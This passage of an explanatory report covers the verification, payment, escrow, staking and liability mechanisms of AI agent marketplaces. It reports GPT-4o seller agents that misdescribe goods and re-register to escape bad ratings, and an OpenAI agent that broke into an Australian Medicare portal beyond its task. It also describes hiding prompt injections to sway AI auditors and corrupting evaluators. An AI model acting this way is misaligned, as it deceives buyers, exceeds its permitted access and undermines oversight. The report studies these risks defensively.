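An agent can also leave a bad record behind by moving to another blockchain. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found no correlation between their scores on the two chains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal, would link an agent's identities across chains and keep penalties in force even after the owner removes a link. An owner could presumably still abandon all the linked identities and register a new agent. Xiong and colleagues propose fixing the ratings on each chain before combining them, because otherwise manipulation on the weakest chain would affect the others.

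Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised their paper after receiving comments, but they don't record what the proposers said or whether the proposers accepted the recommendations. The proposers' public position, in De Rossi and colleagues' draft, is that the registry is meant to publish feedback in a common format so that others can build reputation systems on it. Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for assessing reviewers don't exist yet.

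The validation registry could provide evidence that doesn't depend on customers' opinions. On 26 April 2026, it was running only on test networks while a working group finished part of its design, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026). When 0G Labs (2026) brought ERC-8004 to its own blockchain in June, it deployed only the identity and reputation registries, and in July 0G Labs still described the standard as a draft. The validation registry does not appear to have launched on a main network since. Until it does, a buyer who looks up B through ERC-8004 may find many ratings but no standard record of independent checks on B's work.

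## Verifying work, holding payment and settling disputes

A relies less on B's ratings if it can check the report before the money moves. Tomašev and colleagues sort the available methods into four groups:

| Method | What goes in | What a pass proves | Main cost | What A still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The finished work and a test for it | The work passes A's test | A's own time and computing | The test covers what matters |
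| Third-party audit | The work, the agreed criteria and often the sources | The auditor judged the work acceptable | The auditor's fee | The auditor is competent and independent |
| Cryptographic proof or attested hardware | The exact program, its input and its output | This program produced this output from this input | Extra computing and delay, or special hardware | The program and the input were the right ones, and any special hardware is secure |
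| Agreement among staked checkers | The same work, sent to several checkers who have each put down a deposit | Most checkers gave the same verdict | Several fees and locked-up deposits | Most checkers are honest and don't share the same mistakes |

A can check part of the battery report directly by opening each cited source and redoing the sums. But A hired B because it lacked the time or the databases to do the research, so A would have trouble noticing what the report leaves out.

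An auditor may know more than A does. An AI auditor is cheap enough for an $8 job, but it has to read the work it is judging, so B can hide a prompt injection in the report that tells the auditor to approve it. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* that persuasive wording alone can change an honest model's verdict while the facts stay the same. A could send the auditor only the figures and sources, which protects the check on the figures but leaves B's argument unexamined.

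Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation ran correctly, but not that its data or its answer is accurate. With a zero-knowledge proof, C can show that it ran B's query correctly on its whole database without revealing the rest of the data. The proof is still valid if the database understates sales by a third. Attested hardware is a protected part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement about which code it ran. *A402* (2026) uses such hardware to make a payment final only if the seller's machine has executed the request correctly and delivered the result. Gong describes another approach, EigenAI, which makes a model's output reproducible so that others can run it again and challenge a mismatch. This could expose B if it advertised an expensive model and used a cheap one. But even if B used the advertised model, the answer could still be wrong.

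With staked checkers, several agents judge the same work, and those who sided with the majority get the reward. In *TessIndex* (2026), each tool call or model call produces a signed receipt, verifiers check the receipts, and the escrow pays only once the verifiers agree. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%. If all five run on the same model and misread the same table, they are no better than a single checker. Because the reward depends on agreeing with the others, whether or not they are right, a checker that expects them to approve can approve without reading anything and still get paid.

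A check can also fail by rejecting good work. Sun and colleagues call a check sound if it limits how often bad work passes, and complete if an honest provider can get good work accepted within a reasonable time and cost. They assessed 12 systems and standards for agent commerce, and none was fully sound or fully complete. Seven were sound under extra conditions, such as trust in particular hardware, and five were not sound. Four were complete under extra conditions, four were not complete, and completeness didn't apply to the other four.

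### Splitting a task until A can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which A keeps splitting a task until it can check each part, and must choose the check before handing a part over. Some parts may have to go to people. The contract names the check and the penalty for failing it. It should also protect B, for example with compensation if A cancels.

Much of the battery report, such as its sales figures, growth rates and quotations, is easy to divide up, but the conclusion about where the market is heading is harder. A could break it into smaller questions, but choosing the right questions is a large part of what A is paying B to do, and A can't write a test for a fact it doesn't know is missing. A strict reading of the rule wouldn't let A delegate the conclusion at all.

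Checking can also cost almost as much as the work. If the report contains 20 figures and each costs 30 cents to verify, a full check costs $6 on an $8 job. Checking five at random would cost A $1.50. If B had invented four of the 20, A would catch at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one were false, A would miss it 75% of the time. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable defence against widespread fabrication, but they will often miss a single wrong number, even one that decides the report's conclusion.

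### How B vouches for C

Since A can't inspect C's work, it has to rely on B's signed attestation. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, the attestation records that C finished the subtask, gives the work a quality score of 0.87 and lists the computing C used. A then checks B's own work and, separately, whether B checked C's work properly. In a longer chain, each agent does this for its own suppliers, and B hands over the full set of attestations with the report. If A accepts, it signs a credential stating that B completed this task to this specification, and B can show the credential to later customers.

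The weakness is that B benefits from a generous score, since it has already paid C and receives its own $8 only if A accepts the report. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's checking process. An attestation would also be more useful if A could repeat the check behind it. B could include a fingerprint of C's file, the published accounts it used for comparison and the differences it found. A could then redo one comparison and judge roughly how far to trust the others. B may not want to reveal its supplier to its customer, but it could leave out C's name and still provide most of this.

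### Paying per request with x402

B bought C's figures with a per-request payment. Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for such payments, in May 2025, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". B asks C's server for the figures, and the server replies with this code, a price and payment instructions. B signs an authorisation for $1 in a stablecoin and repeats the request. A separate service, the facilitator, checks the signature and B's balance and submits the payment to the blockchain. C's server then returns the figures. Coinbase counts more than 100 million x402 transactions, with an annualised volume of nearly $600 million, according to Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments*.

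*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes three versions of x402. The buyer can pay a fixed price, authorise a maximum and pay for actual use, or deposit money once and sign a voucher for each request. In all three, the seller's claim to the money depends on the buyer's signature and the seller's own records. No version holds the money and returns it if the seller fails to deliver. The buyer can't reverse a fixed-price payment, so B can recover its dollar only if C chooses to send it back.

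The order of payment and delivery can also cause either side to lose out. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reproduced the problem for both sides. In a test of x402's voucher version, the server released the service after checking the voucher but before securing the money behind it. In MPP, a rival payment protocol, a server accepted a payment but failed to deliver, and the buyer had no recorded right to a later delivery. The proposed repairs are to reserve the money before delivery and to record what the buyer is owed as soon as the payment goes through. Neither repair covers a delivery that arrives on time but is wrong.

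### Who can release the money

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, A creates a job and names an evaluator and an expiry date. A then pays $8 into an escrow contract and can't withdraw the money on its own. B does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a fingerprint of the file. The evaluator can complete the job, which pays B, or reject it, which refunds A. If the evaluator does neither before the expiry date, A gets its money back.

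The evaluator can be an outside party, a program that checks a proof, or A itself. The specification includes a warning that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, but no appeal process. If A is its own evaluator, it can read the report, do nothing and collect the refund when the job expires. B also goes unpaid if an honest outside evaluator goes offline. Sun and colleagues therefore rate ERC-8183 as offering no completeness.

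Tomašev and colleagues prefer an arrangement in which A is taken to accept the work unless it objects within a fixed period after delivery. B puts a deposit into the escrow before starting, and A must post a bond of the same size to object. If a program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Treating silence as acceptance protects B from a buyer that never replies, but a buyer that doesn't check the work in time pays for it even if it is bad.

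Ordinary purchases need a different trigger for releasing payment, because the seller's booking or order system usually records whether delivery has happened. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have designed an escrow that works like a hotel's hold on a credit card. An operator releases the money once the seller's system reports that it has issued the ticket or shipped the parcel, and the buyer can reclaim it after a deadline. The escrow's deadlines have to be coordinated with the seller's, or an airline may release the seat while the escrow still holds the passenger's money. A signed receipt shows who reported the delivery, but doesn't prove that the supplier delivered anything. The design has no measured results yet.

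These protections are arriving more slowly than the payments. Escrow and dispute resolution were still to come when OKX's market opened, Castro reported. OKX's partner GenLayer is contributing technology for disputes, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*, and OKX plans to turn its payment protocol into an implementation of ERC-8183. Outside developers are also building on the market. In HackQuest's *Docket Arbiter*, two AI evaluators judge each submission separately. The service pays automatically if they reach the same verdict with high confidence, and otherwise flags the job for arbitration.

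### A disputed report

Suppose A and B use the kind of contract that Tomašev and colleagues propose. A pays $8 into escrow and B adds a $4 deposit. A has 48 hours to object by posting a $4 bond. The loser of a dispute forfeits their $4, with $3 going to a panel of three and $1 to the winner.

B delivers the report. The next morning, A checks five figures and finds that C's number for the largest manufacturer is a third below the one in the company's published accounts. A posts its bond. A program could settle the dispute if the contract named those accounts as the standard, but the contract only asks for "accurate" figures. B replies that C counted only home batteries, while the accounts also include industrial ones.

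The panel receives the contract, the report, C's file and B's attestation. It also needs to see what A asked for and what B paid for, which is why Gong recommends one linked record of the mandate, the quote, the payment and the delivery receipt. Two members decide that B should have mentioned the narrower definition, and vote for A. The third votes for B. The contract carries out the majority's decision, shown in the second row:

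| Outcome | A | B | C | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't object | −$8 | +$7 | +$1 | $0 |
| A objects and wins | +$1 | −$5 | +$1 | +$3 |
| A objects and loses | −$12 | +$8 | +$1 | +$3 |

The table covers only payments between the parties and leaves out B's other costs. C keeps its dollar in every case, even though it supplied the misleading number. The x402 payment is final, but B can ask C for compensation under their own agreement. Legal liability is a separate question.

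The bond gives A only a weak reason not to dispute good work. Compared with staying silent, A gains $9 if it wins a dispute and loses $4 if it doesn't, so a dishonest A profits on average from disputing sound reports if the panel sides with it more than 31% of the time. Panel members may well make that many mistakes, since each earns only a dollar for reading a market report.

### When a stake makes honesty pay

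A stake can also discourage cheating before any dispute begins. In a warrant, the seller backs a claim about quality with a stake, and forfeits it if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, write the seller's profit on each sale as:

*profit = price − true production cost − forfeited stake*

Suppose B charges $8 for a report that costs $6 to research honestly or $2 to invent. An honest B earns $2. Let *p* be the chance that a buyer successfully challenges an invented report, and *E* the stake. A cheating B earns $6 − *p* × *E* on average. The price is the same in both cases, so only the difference in cost matters, and cheating loses if:

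*p × E > cost saved by cheating*

With a stake of $8 and a saving of $4, the chance of a successful challenge must exceed one half. If the buyer also gets a refund, the price counts as part of the stake. In the disputed report, B risked $12 in total, so a chance of just over one third would be enough.

Someone also has to bother to challenge. Suppose a challenge costs the buyer *k*, and a successful challenger receives the stake. If the buyer puts the chance of success at *μ*, challenging is worthwhile if:

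*μ × E > k*

If a challenge costs the buyer $1 and wins it the seller's $8 stake when the seller lied, the buyer should challenge if it sees more than a one in eight chance of a lie. If the marketplace kept the forfeited stakes, buyers would have no financial reason to challenge.

The two conditions conflict when buyers can't see the quality of what they bought. If nearly every seller is honest, random challenges lose money. Buyers then stop challenging and cheating becomes profitable again, so even a well-designed warrant may leave some cheating. With these numbers, and checks that are always accurate, the market would in theory settle where sellers invent one report in eight and buyers challenge half of all reports. Doubling the stake would halve both rates.

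### TruthMarketTwin

Lei and colleagues tested warrants in May 2026 with a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Each run had ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. Sellers chose what to make and how to describe it, while the platform fixed the prices:

| | Good item | Cheap item | Cheap item sold as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Price | $8 | $3 | $8 |
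| Worth to the buyer | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Seller's profit | $4 | $1 | $6 |
| Buyer's gain | $4 | $1 | −$4 |

In one version of the market, buyers had only ratings to judge sellers by. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, with a stake of $8 on a good item, and buyers could challenge it for $1. Cheating saved a seller only $2, so it was unprofitable once the chance of a successful challenge exceeded one quarter.

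The researchers also ran pressure tests, in which sellers read a message about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. The simulated costs and prices stayed the same. The results are averages over five runs:

| Condition | Misdescribed items sold: ratings only | Same, with warrants | Sellers' profit: ratings only | Same, with warrants | Buyers' gain: ratings only | Same, with warrants |
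|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 | $1,234 | $1,625 | $776 | $1,485 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | $1,506 | $1,584 | $1,432 | $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | $1,449 | $1,530 | $1,351 | $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | $1,543 | $1,575 | $1,447 | $1,565 |

Without pressure, the share of misdescribed sales fell from 13% to 3% with warrants, and both sides did better. Warrants also helped under two of the three kinds of pressure. In the price war, the difference of 1.8 items is small compared with the variation between runs. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers, cited by Lei and colleagues, also found that warrants reduced cheating.

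In the ratings-only figures, sellers seem more honest under pressure, but sellers in the pressure tests could also message each other, so the table doesn't show that pressure caused the difference.

The comparison is not a fair test of ratings. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so in every run, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. Under those conditions a profit-maximizing seller would always cheat, but GPT-4o cheated much less than that.

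It is also unclear how the warrants worked. In the market without pressure, sellers sold 364.6 good items, 83.0 cheap ones and 14.0 misdescribed ones per run. At profits of $4, $1 and $6 each, these add up to exactly the reported total of $1,625.40, so that total includes no forfeited stakes. Either the misdescribed items were sold without warrants, or no challenge succeeded, or the totals leave out penalties. If the totals are complete, the warrants worked only through the threat of a penalty, perhaps helped by instructions that explained it to every seller.

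In a separate part of the study, Lei and colleagues asked sellers in a ratings-only market about their plans. Every seller said it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last, and 63% of answers favoured taking a new identity to escape bad reviews. The questions offered only two options, one of them openly exploitative, so the answers are weak evidence of what agents would plan unprompted. But sellers did take new identities about 11 times per run. They also listed 131.6 misdescribed items per run, almost three times the number in the main comparison. Lei and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, so the exact size of the effect seems unreliable. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models may cheat more or less, or find weaknesses that it missed.

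### When the panel can be wrong

TruthMarketTwin reveals an item's true quality after the sale, so a challenge never goes to the wrong side. Disputes about research have no such answer key. Let *c* be the share of all reports that buyers challenge, *d* the share of invented reports that a panel catches, and *f* the share of honest ones that it wrongly condemns. An honest seller now risks its stake too, so honesty pays better than cheating only if:

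*c × (d − f) × E > cost saved by cheating*

Suppose B again stakes $8 and saves $4 by cheating, and buyers challenge every report. If the panel judges both honest and dishonest reports correctly 80% of the time, honesty still pays better, though mistaken rulings cut an honest B's average profit from $2 to 40 cents per report. If the panel is right 70% of the time, an honest B loses an average of 40 cents per report and a cheating B earns 40 cents. If the panel is only guessing, *d* equals *f*, and no stake is large enough to make honesty pay better than cheating.

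A marketplace that counts only successful frauds will miss the harm to honest sellers. *Diagon* (2026), a test market in which agents hire each other, therefore tracks false disputes, where a seller gets less than the agreed price for work that passed an objective test.

### Dishonest checkers

A provider may find it cheaper to corrupt the evaluator that checks its work than to do the work. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes four ways to do this. The provider can bribe an evaluator, secretly run the evaluator itself, fill the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or insert its own evaluator into a job while the blockchain is still processing the assignment. The suggested defences include deposits that evaluators lose for misconduct, unpredictable random selection of evaluators, and monitoring for evaluators that approve work unusually often.

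Random selection helps less with small panels. An attacker who controls 30% of the pool has a 22% chance of holding the majority on a panel of three, and an 8% chance on a panel of eleven. But eleven reviewers would probably cost more than the report. Kleros, a dispute system that Sun and colleagues examined, chooses jurors in proportion to their stakes, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting one stake among many identities, though a rich attacker can still buy a larger share.

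Deposits have a similar limit, because they deter bribery only if an evaluator expects to lose more than the bribe, and that requires someone to be able to prove misconduct. When the disputed work is a market forecast, a bribed approval may look exactly like an honest difference of opinion.

### Who can afford the stake

Stakes favour providers with spare money. If B sells 24 reports a day and each $8 stake stays locked for a 48-hour objection period, B has $384 tied up at any time, while it makes $48 a day in profit if it works honestly. A shorter period would free the money sooner but give buyers less time to find mistakes.

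TruthMarketTwin's own numbers show how this could push small sellers towards cheap goods. A seller has $18 to spend per round. If someone else finances the stakes, the seller can make and warrant four good items and earn $16. If the stakes come out of the same $18, it can afford only one good item with a warranty, plus three cheap items, and earns $7. That is less than the $9 it would earn from nine honestly described cheap items.

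Buyers face the same problem, since a buyer who can't afford the bond can't object. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. They suggest several levels of service, with minimum reliability for every user and compulsory checks for sensitive tasks such as financial transactions.

Paying in instalments would also help, and OKX has proposed adding partial claims to ERC-8183. If A pays for the report in four $2 parts and accepts each before B starts the next, inventing one part saves B only about $1. A $2 stake then deters cheating as well as the $8 stake did for the whole report. A can easily accept or reject the part with the sales figures. The part with the conclusion also has a smaller stake, but it is no easier for A to check than before.

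## Rules, responsibility and liability in agent marketplaces

Escrow and stakes work with small sums. In the dispute over the battery report, neither A nor B had more than $12 at risk. If the person had invested $5,000 in a battery maker because of C's wrong figure and lost it, the escrow would hold nothing to repay them. It also wouldn't help people outside the deal, such as a supplier whose confidential invoice a bad skill leaked. For losses like these, someone has to set rules, act when things go wrong and pay.

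### Four sources of rules

A marketplace operator can write rules into its terms and enforce them itself. It sees every listing, can suspend a seller within minutes and can change a rule the day after an attack, so it can act faster than any other rule-maker. Users have to assume that the operator will act against sellers even when it benefits from their fees or downloads, and that someone is on duty when a warning arrives.

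Open protocols and ledgers are most useful when strangers can't agree on an operator to trust. The same published code applies to everyone, a seller can take its track record from one market to another, and no company can quietly delete a complaint. Users still have to assume that the code does what the parties meant and that the recorded information is true. They may also have no recourse after a mistake, since ERC-8183 has no appeal process.

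Industry standards draw on engineers who know the systems, and they let rival companies' products work together. Customers can require compliance in a contract without waiting for a law to pass. Their weakness is that they rely on companies to agree to rules that cost them money, and to follow those rules when nobody is checking.

Law can bind companies that never agreed to it and compensate people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions that lawmakers could even ban transactions with unregistered agents, so that regulators could expel agents that break the rules. But law works only if the authorities hear about the harm and can identify and reach a responsible company, which is hard if C's owner is anonymous or abroad.

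### Duties for marketplace operators

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) combines these approaches for skill registries. Under its proposal, governments would regulate the marketplaces that distribute add-ons, not the AI models. A marketplace would have to be able to show from its own records what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it stopped.

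Bouzoukas illustrates the need with a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails and saves the attachments. Someone adds a skill advertised as a tool for matching invoices with payments, and gives it access to all of the team's email and files because the job seems to need it. A week later, a supplier calls because the skill has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can tell which skill ran, who published it, whether it changed after installation or whether switching it off stops it.

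The table applies the six proposed duties to this leak. The last column adds who could carry out each one.

| Duty | Effect on the invoice leak | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher and version history | Shows who published the skill and whether its files changed | Registry |
| Plain disclosure of access, with minimal permissions by default | Warns the team, which would probably have accepted anyway | Registry, with the agent's maker enforcing the limits |
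| Restricted mode for risky actions | Could have held the email until a person approved it | Agent's maker |
| Activity history that users can read | Shows which attachment went where, and when | Agent's maker |
| Working kill switch | Stops further leaks after the supplier's call | Registry and agent's maker together |
| Removal deadline and notification | Warns other teams that installed the skill | Registry, if it knows who they are |

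Only the restricted mode had a good chance of preventing the leak. It works best if reconciling invoices never requires emailing outsiders. If the skill's advertised job includes sending queries to suppliers, the restriction would interrupt ordinary work. The other duties mostly limit the damage and provide evidence, which is what Bouzoukas mainly wants from them.

The last column shows a problem with the proposal. A registry such as ClawHub distributes files that then run on the team's own computer. Its records show who uploaded the files but not what they do once they run. To answer all four questions from its own records, the registry would need a continuous report of the team's emails and files, which would create a new privacy risk. It would make more sense for the agent's maker to keep the activity log on the team's side, somewhere the skill can't edit it. The kill switch also depends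 on the agent's maker, because the agent has to check a list of banned skills before each run. A law that put all six duties on registries would therefore require many of them to do things they can't.

Version records also miss changes to instructions kept outside a skill's files. Air Security's test skill took its instructions from a web page, so its history would have looked clean because its files never changed.

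Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish the share of skills with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the typical time taken to disable and remove a malicious skill. Independent reviewers would check samples against the logs. The removal time can make a marketplace look faster than it is at stopping harm. If it removes the invoice skill an hour after deciding that the skill is malicious, it reports one hour, although the skill may have been leaking files for a week.

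Consumer protection agencies could enforce these duties, and public bodies could write them into their purchasing contracts without any new law.

### Recourse from A to B to C

Good records alone don't compensate anyone. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's figure causes a loss, A claims from B and B claims from C. A can't claim from C directly because they have no agreement. B remains liable to A for C's work because B took on the whole job. In practice, the companies behind the agents make and pay these claims, since software can't own money or appear in court.

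Contract terms can leave little to claim. Suppose the person pays A's company $20, loses $5,000 because of the report, and every contract limits compensation to the price paid, as software terms often do:

| | Receives | Pays | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | $20 from A's company | – | $4,980 |
| **A's company** | $8 from B's company | $20 | $12 |
| **B's company** | $1 from C's company | $8 | $7 |
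| **C's company** | – | $1 | $1 |

C made the mistake, but its company loses the least. Without the limits, the full $5,000 could pass down to C's company, but only if it has that much money and B's company can prove its case. If C's company has closed, B's company bears the loss.

Proof is difficult because harm can have many causes. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possibilities in *Virtual Agent Economies*: a fault in the model, a fault in the software around it, bad input data, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, harmful behaviour emerging from agents' interactions, and failed safeguards. C may have sold a wrong number, B's model may have misread a correct one, or A may have passed on a vague request. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tamper-proof ledgers and standard audit trails, which they say make the question of who is liable manageable, though they don't settle it.

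OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* warns that every party could blame another when an agent causes harm. It argues that at least one human entity, such as a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. If a chain of three companies is involved, this principle doesn't specify which of them should be accountable.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who is liable, using "liability firebreaks". These are points in the delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions.

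Suppose the contract puts a firebreak at the point where B is about to buy from C. If B's company accepts liability, it owes A for C's mistakes as well as its own, and in effect insures everyone above it in the chain. A doesn't need to know that C exists. If B's company doesn't accept liability, B stops and asks the person whether to use C.

If B accepts liability, it has to charge more. B earns $2 on an honest $8 report. If one report in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 claim, claims cost an average of $5 per report, and B would have to charge $13 to keep its $2 profit. An investor would probably pay the extra $5, but a curious householder wouldn't want to. B can offer each of them a suitable price only if A passes on what the report is for.

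B loses less by stopping to ask for approval, so it may ask too often, and approval fatigue then makes the person likely to click yes. In the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", where someone without real control is in the chain mainly to absorb the blame. To avoid this, B would have to explain in its request what C would do, who would pay for a mistake and what the report would look like without C's data.

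A promise to accept liability is also worth no more than the company making it can pay. B's owner could set up a company with $500 in the bank and have it accept unlimited liability for thousands of reports. A would need to check for insurance or reserves as well as a signature.

### Contracts and mistakes under current law

Existing law already addresses some questions about who is responsible for what an agent does. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed what they did. The act calls such programs "electronic agents" but treats them as tools, so a company that uses an agent generally has to honour what the agent agrees to. A seller whose agent accepts a low offer will struggle to escape the deal by arguing that they never saw it.

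The act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program cancel the transaction if the program offered no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. This protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it doesn't clearly protect one whose own agent makes that mistake.

Courts have also refused to treat software as separately responsible for its actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after flying. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it applies the familiar principle that a business is responsible for what it tells customers.

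Mistakes between two programs are harder to resolve. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, because the programs only did what they were programmed to do. That approach suits programs with fixed rules, but it is awkward to apply to B, which decided to pay D after reading C's reply, even though nobody at B's company had ever thought about D.

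The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and the destruction of an individual's data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who lost $5,000 on a bad investment would have to rely on contract or negligence law instead.

### What insurers offer

Insurance could pay for harm when a liable company can't, but ordinary policies may not cover agents. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them could lose cover for its agent's mistakes.

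Some companies also sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links cover to an audit against its own standard. These products are for businesses that build or use AI. A customer buying an $8 report benefits only if the seller has a policy that covers the customer's kind of loss.

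An insurer has a reason to investigate things that a small buyer can't, such as whether B keeps logs and checks its suppliers. Buyers would then rely on the insurer's audit, and the insurer would rely on past claims to set its prices. There are few past claims so far, and companies have mostly decided for themselves which incidents to disclose.

### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia shows how much can depend on that decision. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

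The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The direct harm was therefore small, and the case is mainly useful as evidence about reporting. Information Age reconstructed the sequence from emails and messages that the government released to parliament:

| Period | Length | What happened |
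|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The breach went unnoticed until OpenAI reviewed billions of past test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had documented the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning travelled from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes in it.

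*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. This deadline would have cut about 28 days from the 92-day delay. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts at discovery and doesn't require anyone to look for incidents. Faster reporting also needs monitoring by the agent's operator and a government contact that treats the report as urgent.

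Australia plans to make AI breach reporting mandatory. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government will create an AI regulator and introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

The length of the deadline is still open, but companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. There is a good reason for this. Let *F* be the penalty after a prompt report, *H* the penalty if the authorities uncover a breach that the company hid, and *q* the chance that they do. A company that cares only about money reports if:

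*F < q × H*

Services Australia did not detect the breach itself, so *q*, the chance that a hidden breach is detected, may be low. If it is 10% and the penalty for hiding a breach is $1 million, the penalty after a report must stay below $100,000. But if that penalty were close to zero, companies would have less reason to prevent breaches. The Australian government is therefore also considering a separate offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

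Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. No court has tested that view, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Anyone outside a delegation chain can end up in Services Australia's position, although OpenAI's agent was not working for a marketplace in that case. The agency had no contract with OpenAI and no access to its logs, so recourse from A to B to C would not have helped the agency.

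### Official guidance

In the US, most of the official work comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It asked for comments on agent identity and received more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the main result so far, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a log of its actions that it can't alter. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it has yet to publish its detailed practice guide.

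In 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include strict limits on an agent's network access, ways to shut it down quickly, and a channel for outsiders to report problems.

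The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or oversight. It counts actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. The Medicare breach fits the definition, but a leak caused by malicious instructions in an invoice skill would not. The definition makes sense for a document about training and testing advanced models, but a marketplace that copied it for its own reporting rules would miss many of the attacks it most needs to know about.

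Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The practices ask operators to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. But they are voluntary and address the company that runs the agent, so a victim can't require the company to do either.

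Security agencies from the US, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice in May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It lists accountability as one of five groups of risks. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring tells clients to build defensible records of how they reduce risk. Voluntary guidance could matter in court, because a judge may ask why a company ignored well-known advice.

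### What the industry has agreed and published

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which divides responsibility by role. Developers train models to resist attacks. Deployers, the businesses that offer agents to users, isolate the agents, limit their access and keep audit logs "where appropriate". Tool providers, the websites that agents visit, and users also have roles.

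The brief favours fixed limits outside the model rather than relying on attack detection, and warns that approval requests may give only an illusion of oversight if people click through them. This agrees with much of the test evidence on prompt injection and approvals. The brief is less useful for settling a dispute because it sets no deadlines, doesn't say who pays for a loss, and gives marketplace operators no role of their own, although it mentions directories of vetted tools. If the invoice skill came from an open registry, the developer, the deployer and the finance team could each name something another should have done.

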